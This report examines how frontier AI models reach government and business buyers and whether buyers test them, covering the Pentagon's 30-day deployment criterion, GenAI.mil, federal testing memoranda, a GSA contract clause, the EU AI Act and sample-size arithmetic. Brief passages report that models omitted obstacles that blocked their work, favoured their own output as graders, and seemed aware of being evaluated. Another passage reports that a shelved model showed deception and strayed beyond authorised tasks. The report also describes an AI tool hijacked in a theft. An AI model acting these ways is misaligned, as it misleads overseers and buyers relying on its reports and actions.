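OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra through several routes in 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave the model to some organisations first and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users over the next few days. Businesses could also get it through OpenAI's API, which lets their software send requests to the model, or through the cloud platforms Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock.

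A buyer may prefer a cloud platform whose security it has already approved. Public agencies often buy from a reseller, which sells other companies' products through contracts it already holds, and some use a government-wide agreement. A new model can also arrive without any purchase, as an update to software the buyer already uses. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 became available in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software (futurework.blog, *GPT-5.2 in Microsoft 365 Copilot and in Microsoft Foundry*, 2025). As with AI scribes, such an update can make a buyer's earlier test results out of date.

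The table shows roughly who tests what.

| Step | Who usually checks | What they mainly check |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Dangerous abilities, safeguards and benchmark scores |
| Cloud platform | The cloud company and government security officials | Whether data stay protected |
| Reseller | Contract staff | Price and terms |
| Upgrade of an existing product | The product's vendor | Whether its features still work |
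| Daily use | The buyer, if anyone | Whether the output is right for its own cases |

Only the buyer can do the last check. When a model reaches the buyer through a long chain of companies, that check can seem unnecessary, because each company may assume that another has already measured the model's accuracy.

### The Pentagon's 30-day criterion

In a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, directed its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with vendors that would let it deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the department's head, made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

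Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate, along with slow contracting, hiring and security approval. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Officials must report how fast they deploy AI. The department will base its funding decisions mainly on use and "mission impact", which could include accuracy but is much harder to measure than use.

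Lawyers at Holland & Knight expect the strategy to change which vendors win contracts. Their *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* suggests that competitions may give more weight to how often a vendor updates its models, how the models perform in use, and whether the vendor accepts any lawful military use. In a guide, the reseller Carahsoft says the strategy emphasizes "speed, iteration, and adoption—not perfection".

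The department has serious reasons for wanting speed. Hegseth describes military AI as a race and argues that staff should not have to work with models that are months or years old. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* links the memorandum partly to China's military build-up. In the same article, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, says the department had historically not deployed AI "to its full potential". An old model also makes mistakes that a newer one would avoid, so a long approval process can cause errors.

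This argument is strongest for routine paperwork that staff can correct. But the same memorandum covers AI agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and the 30-day criterion makes no exception for them. Hegseth wants feedback from users "within days not years", which should expose obvious faults quickly but won't expose errors that users fail to notice.

Thirty days is also much less time than the department's own approvals usually take. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), Navy engineering officer Sean Courtney compared how the armed services buy AI. The paper found that authorising software to run on military networks, which is mainly a security check, routinely takes three to six months or longer. A department manual also requires government testers to use data independent of the contractor's training data. Because the manual is not a statute, the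 board could presumably waive that rule unless a law also requires it.

Some of the delay produces little useful evidence. Each service sets its own standard for adequate testing, and none has to accept another's results. If the Air Force certified a tool for predicting engine faults, the Navy would still evaluate a similar tool for ship turbines from the beginning. Courtney recommends shared standards, which could save time without eliminating testing.

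### How long GPT-4 took

Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* contrasts the 30-day target with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret work. That figure comes from Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers*, which reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had worked on the project for about 18 months. The work must therefore have begun around November 2022, about four months before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public.

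The 30-day target starts at public release, so a fair comparison should also measure the wait for GPT-4 from its public release. That wait then looks shorter or longer than 18 months, depending on which event marks its end.

| Event | Date | Time since the model's public release |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft announces GPT-4 in the top-secret cloud | 7 May 2024 | 14 months |
| Microsoft announces authorisation of its OpenAI service for top-secret work | 16 January 2025 | 22 months |
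| Microsoft announces GPT-5.2 in the secret and top-secret clouds | 15 January 2026 | 35 days |

When Microsoft installed GPT-4, officials could not use it for top-secret work because the government had not yet accredited it, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). By the time Microsoft announced the authorisation in *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), the service also offered the newer GPT-4o.

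GPT-5.2 came close to the target only six days after the memorandum's date, so the new policy can hardly explain its speed. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability* (2026) says that government customers had asked for faster access. Another likely reason is that the government had already authorised the service as a whole, which let Microsoft add a model without repeating the entire process. That can save months, but it also removes a point at which someone might have asked how well the new model does the agency's work. In the announcement, Microsoft promised better reasoning and analysis but gave no test results.

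Adding a new vendor still took much longer than 30 days. The Department of War announced on 9 February 2026 that it would bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial chatbots, and launched it on 31 August, nearly seven months later. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the launch followed months of security testing. The department accredited this version, called ChatGPT Mil, to handle sensitive unclassified information. The launch announcement gave no accuracy results.

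### Who uses GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. According to Joint Base San Antonio's account of the launch, posters around the Pentagon and an email from Hegseth encouraged everyone to start using it. Hegseth wrote that the tool was already on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors.

Officials have since announced several totals. Those in the table come from a Department of War release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and from officials' remarks reported by GovCIO, DefenseScoop (2026) and Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026).

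| When | People who had used it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | More than 800,000 | GovCIO |
| 9 February | More than 1 million | Department of War |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million | DefenseScoop |
| June | 1.5 million | DefenseScoop |
| 22 September | 1.7 million, about 500,000 of them using generative AI almost daily | Harper |

Only about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI before, though officials disagree about whether that figure dates from December 2025 or from January 2025, when the administration began. The growth is large either way. These totals count everyone who has ever used the platform, but some reports have described them differently. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described the June figure as daily users, which is hard to reconcile with half a million near-daily users three months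 later.

Two days after an official put the total at 1.7 million, Graham (2026) reported that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week. The 1.7 million figure may have been out of date, since the department had already used it on 31 August (Fortune, 2026) and ChatGPT and Grok had only just joined the platform. The officials may also have counted users differently.

None of these figures measures whether the answers were right. In February the department cited "100% uptime" as evidence of the platform's "proven reliability", but a chatbot that is always available can still misread a travel regulation. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said in September that it needed to be more deliberate about making sure its models were "fit for purpose". He was talking mainly about the shortage of computing power, but matching models to tasks would also require measuring how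 well each model does each task.

Contract terms also affected which models Pentagon staff could use. The Pentagon had planned to include Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic wanted to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and uses connected with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon's later actions against Anthropic were illegal. Claude was still not available on the portal when ChatGPT and Grok were added.

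### Why the developer's tests are not enough

Frontier developers test their models far more than most vendors of earlier tools did. OpenAI reports its tests in a document called a system card. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a recent system card, which covers biological and cyber threats, the risk of AI speeding up its own development, and whether users can get around the model's safeguards. Few buyers could run such tests themselves, but a model could pass all of them and still get a benefits claim wrong.

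Developers also publish benchmark scores, which vary a lot between tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to OpenAI, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. For an office that wants a model to update customer records, the mathematics score is weak evidence that the model will do the job well.

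A model's behavior also depends on the product around it. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its November models, reported that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. A buyer that gets the same model through another company's product may not get those instructions.

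Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has shown that buyers can learn a lot by testing models on their own work. It gives models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marks the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) argues that benchmarks can mislead employers because they often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

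In November 2026 Epoch tested six models. None met its employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These two models scored about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, so a buyer relying on it would have seen little reason to prefer either.

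The same test shows why buyers need to retest a model after an upgrade. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. If Epoch marked both rounds the same way, Anthropic's update raised its score by about 17 points within weeks, while OpenAI's made almost no difference on this work. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so buyers have good reason not to let a model mark its own test.

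A combined index can hide large differences by averaging them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a 164, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering, 167 to 164.

But a hospital or police force can't simply adopt Epoch's ranking. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, built a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields with help from 14 specialist data suppliers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on this benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they found it weak at software engineering. They deliberately left out government work to focus on the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most. A public agency would therefore learn little from that ranking about how well the models would handle its own letters and case files.

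### How far the comparison with earlier tools holds

Frontier models reach buyers in many of the same ways as earlier AI tools. Agencies get them at almost no cost, find them inside software they already own, or see other agencies using them. The incentives are also similar. A Pentagon manager whose project must report its speed and number of users every month has little reason to spend time looking for errors.

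Outsiders now test new models much sooner after release than they used to. Epic's first sepsis model had been on sale for about three years before anyone published an independent validation, while Epoch and SemiAnalysis both published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in the month it came out. These tests covered general ability and tasks the testers chose, so most buyers still had no validation for their own uses. But the results give a buyer a better starting point than a police department had when Clearview AI offered it a free trial in 2019.

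Developers also sometimes restrict access to their models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and asked them to use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use.

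OpenAI went further that September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief said the model did not meet its standards for alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

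The OpenAI case weakens the comparison with earlier tools more than the Anthropic case does. Anthropic was worried mainly about what people might do with Mythos, and a model that is dangerous in a hacker's hands can still be excellent at drafting reports. OpenAI gave up a planned release because it found faults that would have affected its own customers, whereas many vendors of earlier tools sold products without even publishing an error rate.

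Even so, OpenAI set the standard and decided whether its own model met it. A buyer can't count on every developer to hold a model back, and a model that behaves well in general may still do the buyer's work poorly. Holding a model back doesn't conflict with the Pentagon's criterion, since the 30 days begin only at public release. It is harder to reconcile with Hegseth's instruction to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

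Staged release can help buyers if the first organisations to get a model test it on ordinary work and share the results, but it can also complicate later tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that safeguards in Fable 5 sent some requests to a weaker model. A company testing Fable 5 on computer security questions might therefore get some answers from the weaker model without realising it.

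### Agents that act with the buyer's permissions

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until a person relies on it. An agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone checks its work. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and install software. To do this work, an agent needs permissions from the buyer, such as access to an employee's email or the right to change a database.

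Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 67% of the time. Agents sometimes correct their own errors, so the real success rate may be higher, but a buyer can't find it by testing only single answers.

A developer's tests may be a weaker guide to how an agent behaves at work if the model recognises them, because it might behave more carefully during a test than in an ordinary office. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when someone was evaluating it.

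Staff can now create agents without buying anything new. By April 2026 the Pentagon's workforce had used GenAI.mil to make 100,000 of them. Testing each for an hour would take one person more than 50 years. Many probably do something trivial, such as reformatting a document, and don't need that test. But the department would first have to know which agents can change records or send messages, and in September Stanley said it was still looking at how to map the work its agents do.

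Permissions also make agents useful to thieves. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that, according to Binance's investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, which included holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

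In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal disputed how much AI had to do with the hack. He argued that the only novelty was the hijacking of Binance's own AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI. Thieves who had spent months getting inside the company might have succeeded without the tool, perhaps by taking over an employee's account.

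Segal's view makes the case more relevant to buyers because it places the new risk in the victim's own software. An accuracy test might not have revealed that risk, since a tool can do its normal work perfectly and still follow an intruder's instructions. Before giving an agent access to money or records, a buyer also needs to find out whether an outsider could take control of it and what the agent's permissions would then let the outsider do.

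## Rules that require checks before use, and how buyers comply

Some buyers have to check an AI tool before their staff use it, depending on who they are and what the tool does. The table compares five of the main civilian rules.

| Rule | Who must do what | Before what | Who verifies it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum on using AI (M-25-21) | Federal agencies must test high-impact AI and assess its impact | Deployment, or 3 April 2026 for tools already in use | The agency, though the White House budget office can ask for records | The agency must stop using the tool |
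| US memorandum on buying AI (M-25-22) | Federal agencies are encouraged to test | Contract award | The agency, if it chooses to test | Nothing, since the test is optional |
| US contract clause on language models | Vendors must make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a replacement model | The vendor's switch to the new model | The agency, if it runs a test | The agency can suspend use |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI | Vendors must assess their products, and some buyers must assess the effect on people's rights | Sale, and first use | Usually the vendor, with national authorities supervising | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
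| New York City hiring law | Employers must have an independent bias audit and publish a summary | Use, with an audit less than a year old | A city department | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation |

### US federal agencies must test before deployment, not before buying

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It requires agencies with high-impact AI to test it before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback. A tool can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid these requirements just by promising human review.

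The test has to reflect "expected real-world outcomes", which comes close to requiring validation. An agency that can't see inside a vendor's product may query the product itself and examine the answers, or send the vendor test cases and get the results back. The second method is weaker because the vendor runs the test. OMB sets no pass mark for either. It tells agencies to plan how to withdraw AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but doesn't define that level. An agency could therefore find a high error rate, write a plan for managing it and deploy the tool.

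The impact assessment must compare the tool's expected benefit with the agency's existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The reviewer is independent of the vendor but works for the agency that wants the tool, and does not have to repeat the test.

Agencies have several ways to avoid these requirements. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including many in law enforcement, but an agency official can decide in writing that a particular use is not. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. Pilots are exempt if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them, but the memorandum doesn't limit the number of users or months. The memorandum also doesn't cover AI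 that is part of a national security system.

M-25-22, the memorandum on buying AI, only encourages agencies to test products before awarding a contract. An agency can therefore pay for a tool and not run the compulsory test until it is about to start using it. If the tool does badly, the agency then has to admit that the purchase was a mistake.

The same memorandum asks agencies to share what they learn from AI purchases through an online collection run by GSA. Sharing would help with the problem of buyers waiting for each other to test tools. But GAO found in April 2026 that the four agencies it examined, including GSA, were not systematically collecting those lessons, because their policies did not require it. All four agreed to change their policies.

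### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had a year to document that their high-impact tools met the requirements of M-25-21, and had to stop using any that did not. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline. The table shows the status in April 2026 of the agencies that its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers in most detail.

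| Agency | High-impact tools | What the agency reported or published |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 in use | Said it had complied; took four tools out of use |
| Labor | 1 | Said it had complied; paused or ended uses that fell short |
| NASA | 1 | Said safeguards were in place, but listed the independent review and monitoring plan as unfinished |
| State | 2 | Gave no information about appeals for either; retired another tool after a pilot |
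| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 in use | Had not met all the requirements; reclassified another tool |
| Energy | None in use after reclassification | Reclassified both of its tools, including Microsoft's Copilot |
| Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security | No update | Published no updated list and did not respond |

The deadline led a few agencies to stop using tools, but M-25-21 relies on agencies that miss the deadline to switch off their own tools. The Department of Homeland Security had not published an update for its face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, whose impact assessment was unfinished when the department listed the app in January. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this was no excuse because "people knew this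 deadline was coming up".

Even a complete entry shows only that an agency says it followed the required steps. A veteran whose doctor uses an AI tool to review a breast scan would also want to know how many cancers the tool missed.

Waivers were rare. In the one example FedScoop describes, the Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the review was not compulsory because the department had classed the tool as not high-impact. Some agencies had set strict conditions for waivers. The National Archives, for example, allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

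Agencies more often avoided the requirements by deciding that a tool was not high-impact. In January 2026 Homeland Security listed 51 active uses as high-impact. It listed another 46 that OMB's rules presumed to be high-impact but that the department had decided were not. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department argued that ELITE only produces addresses in a standard format and so isn't a principal basis for decisions about anyone. This may be right, but an error in an address could still send officers to the wrong home.

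Agencies prefer reclassification, probably because it removes every requirement at once and needs no annual renewal. A waiver needs a risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification each year. Some reclassifications are sensible. For example, Copilot mostly helps staff with emails and documents, and an agency would waste effort by treating every draft as a decision about someone's rights.

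An agency's statement that it has no high-impact tools may not mean much. The Small Business Administration (SBA) was among the agencies that had identified none, but in September 2026 its inspector general reported that it had no process for finding them. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the agency's list. According to the inspector general, managers said the pilot was not high-impact "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent". Such flags can do serious harm, as those from MiDAS did in Michigan. SBA has agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better way to identify high-impact uses.

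ICE is a clearer example of an agency using a tool before finishing its tests. In January 2026 it began using GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés. ICE classed the tool as high-impact, but FedScoop reported that the agency's entry for it listed "pre-deployment" testing as still in progress.

### A contract clause that gives agencies the right to test

M-25-21 sets requirements for agencies but doesn't bind vendors. A new GSA contract clause binds vendors in purchases of language models and of products in which language models are an important feature. It took effect on 19 October 2026, although contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts. GSA issued the clause as a "deviation", a departure from its normal regulations that stays in effect as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new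 contracts*).

The clause addresses updates made without the agency's knowledge. Before replacing or withdrawing a model, a vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. The vendor must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes the system's answers less accurate or weakens its safeguards. Because that period starts when the vendor identifies the change rather than when it happens, staff may have been relying on worse answers for some time before the agency hears about it.

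Under the GSA's AI contract clause, agencies may also run automated tests on the system as their staff use it, and can suspend use at any time. The clause overrides conflicting terms that an employee accepts by clicking a button, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. FEMA could have used terms like these when it bought its disaster-planning tool.

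The vendor has to make only "reasonable efforts" to provide the new model. If its product uses another company's model and that company decides to withdraw it, the vendor must tell the agency within five business days and do its best to arrange access to a replacement. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the structure of the clause, but warns that an evaluation window doesn't help buyers who lack their own test suite. To use its 15 days well, an agency must already have test cases and people to mark the answers. The terms described here do not require it to run any tests.

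Zava gives an example of how these dates can conflict. At the end of September, Anthropic announced that it would retire a version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on 30 November. It gave 61 days' notice, twice the clause's minimum for a major version. But OpenAI had scheduled its model-testing service to close on the same day, so a company using that service to compare the old and new Claude models would have had to rebuild its tests during those 61 days.

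Much of the public argument over the clause was about other matters. Earlier drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from a presidential order. The final version cut most of that language, and Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar who had warned about promotional prices, responded with "Hallelujah". *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation still worried about the government's right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", which she said could mean very different things to different people. Her concern also applies to accuracy, because a buyer can't learn whether a tool works from a test that doesn't clearly define a wrong answer.

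Palantir had called on GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the final changes but said parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

### The Pentagon's oversight office had three of its ten staff

The Pentagon relies partly on its own Responsible AI policy, which consists of ethical principles adopted in 2020 and six tenets for putting them into practice. The department's AI office provides guidance, while the military services and defence agencies do most of the implementation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined how this was working.

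The auditors asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI use each. Respondents for four of the ten uses said no requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Four also said their offices had not identified operational risks. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and the other seven said someone would.

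A project without matching requirements may still have been tested well under other military rules. The sample is also small compared with the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February 2026, and the department thought the true number was higher. Most of the survey answers date from the summer of 2025, before the department adopted its 30-day criterion for new models, so they describe oversight before the pressure to move fast was strongest. Oversight may have improved or worsened since then.

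The central office had little capacity to help. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI positions, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI.

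Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports obstacles unrelated to staffing: the Marine Corps could not use the department's Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force complained that it had too little information about the data and algorithms in vendors' models.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. These would make oversight more reliable, but neither requires a test before deployment.

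### Europe's duties start later than planned

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" AI, including many tools for hiring, policing, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Before such a tool is sold, it must be checked against requirements for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For most uses, the vendor does this check itself.

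The buyer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the tool appears to put people's health, safety or rights at risk, the buyer must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. Before first using the tool, public bodies and some private organizations, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess its effect on people's rights and notify a national authority.

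These duties don't explicitly require a buyer to measure how often the tool is wrong on the buyer's own cases before using it. A hospital or benefits office could follow the instructions and still use a tool that works poorly for the people it serves. To catch such problems, the Act relies partly on monitoring after sale, which requires vendors to collect and analyse data on how their products perform throughout their lifetime. Some of this data may come from buyers, and the monitoring works only if they find out which outputs were wrong and report them.

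The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards that vendors need to show compliance were late.

The postponement also affects tools sold before the new start date. If a high-risk system is already on the market by then, the Act generally covers it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that buys an established hiring tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the vendor having to meet the high-risk requirements.

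Frontier models come under separate rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluations could expose dangerous faults in a model that thousands of buyers use, but they don't replace a buyer's own tests.

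### New York City's audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, sets a simpler rule for private employers. An employer may use certain automated tools to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about a tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

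The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A program that chose candidates at random would have ratios close to 1 but would be useless. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of data from other employers, whose applicants may be quite different from its own.

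Few employers seem to have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Some of the others may not have used AI to hire. The law also applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law.

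The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible city department, which had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in about two years. Rejected candidates seldom know enough to make one.

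### Do the rules delay useful tools?

Companies that sell to the government argue that such rules are expensive to follow. PSC (2026), a trade association for federal contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and reduce the compliance burden. The Department of Veterans Affairs, itself a buyer of AI tools, has also named difficulty complying with federal policies as one of its challenges in using AI, according to GAO.

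The April deadline offers only limited evidence of harmful delay. Veterans Affairs said it had met the requirements for all 90 high-impact tools it was using, and withdrew four. Without test results for those four, outsiders can't judge whether veterans lost useful tools or avoided harmful ones. Agencies also had plenty of warning. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that they had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration. But this evidence covers only tools that agencies had already adopted. Public lists would not show whether the rules discouraged officials from proposing good tools.

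There is better evidence that the rules produce paperwork than that they make buyers check whether tools work. NASA said its safeguards were in place while its own list showed an unfinished review, and employers in New York can satisfy the law with an audit that doesn't test whether the tool works. Still, the paperwork has been useful to outsiders. Without Homeland Security's published list, the public might not have known that ICE was scanning faces and scoring résumés before it had finished the required checks.

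Weak oversight can also slow buyers down. The Pentagon argued in its 2022 plan that Responsible AI would speed up adoption by giving staff reasons to trust the tools. When the coordinating council stopped meeting, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems that they said collaboration could have helped with. Bot Mutiny reports that while the Air Force was building its own oversight system, for instance, it had trouble finding out how others were handling the same issues.

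## Tests a buyer can run, and how long they take

The rules that require a test mostly leave its design to the buyer, and buyers' tests vary widely. In 2026 KLAS Research and a centre at UPMC, a Pennsylvania hospital system, surveyed 25 health system executives. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that 92% said their organisation evaluates other companies' AI tools before deploying them. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, some organisations run formal test cases with the vendor, some run a limited pilot, and some have a person and the tool code the same records. Of the 25 executives, 11 said they had a data platform or other environment for testing, so at least 12 of the organisations that evaluate tools either have no such environment or have one their executive didn't know about.

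A survey of 25 people can't represent US hospitals, and UPMC promotes its own testing platform, so it benefits if others seem to lack one. The range of methods is still informative because a brief demonstration and a six-month trial both count as evaluation.

### How many cases a test needs

Much of the time a test takes goes on waiting for enough cases. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the sensitivity of a sepsis score. Patients who never develop sepsis add nothing to that estimate, so the hospital has to count true cases. It needs

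n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the sensitivity it expects, d is the margin of error it will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an expected sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of 0.05, that is 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 246 true cases. The table shows how long a hospital with 1,000 eligible patients a month would wait for them.

| Margin of error | True cases needed | If 7% develop the condition | If 1% do |
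|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 246 | About 3,500 patients, or 3.5 months | 24,600 patients, or two years |
| 10 points | 62 | About 890 patients, or just under a month | 6,200 patients, or six months |
| 15 points | 28 | 400 patients, or 12 days | 2,800 patients, or nearly three months |

The formula is only approximate for samples as small as 28. The hospital also has to apply it separately to each group of patients. To get a five-point margin for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, the hospital would need almost three years, even at 7%.

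Many buying decisions don't need such a precise answer. Suppose a hospital requires a sepsis score to catch at least 20 of the next 30 true cases, which would take about two weeks to collect at a 7% sepsis rate. A score that catches 80% of cases would pass about 97% of the time. One that catches 33%, as Epic's first sepsis model did at Michigan Medicine, would pass less than 0.1% of the time. The rule doesn't help with borderline products, since a score that catches 65% would pass about half the time.

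A buyer can measure false alarms faster than missed cases because alerts are usually more common than the condition. At Michigan, 18% of stays triggered an alert and 12% of those alerts were right. Estimating that 12% to within five percentage points takes about 163 alerts, which a hospital with 1,000 patients a month would see in under four weeks.

### Before the award: data the vendor has not seen

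Before signing a contract, a buyer with good records can run each product on past cases whose outcomes it knows, so it doesn't need to wait for new patients.

*Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps for comparing products. The buyer defines the use and identifies every approved product intended for it. It then assembles cases that no vendor used in development, including enough of the most serious ones, and sets the pass mark before testing begins. Only companies that agree to publication under their own names may take part. This condition responds to a 2021 US test of seven eye-screening systems, in which sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and fell short of what the vendors had reported. The researchers withheld the product names at the vendors' request, so buyers could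 not tell which products had performed poorly.

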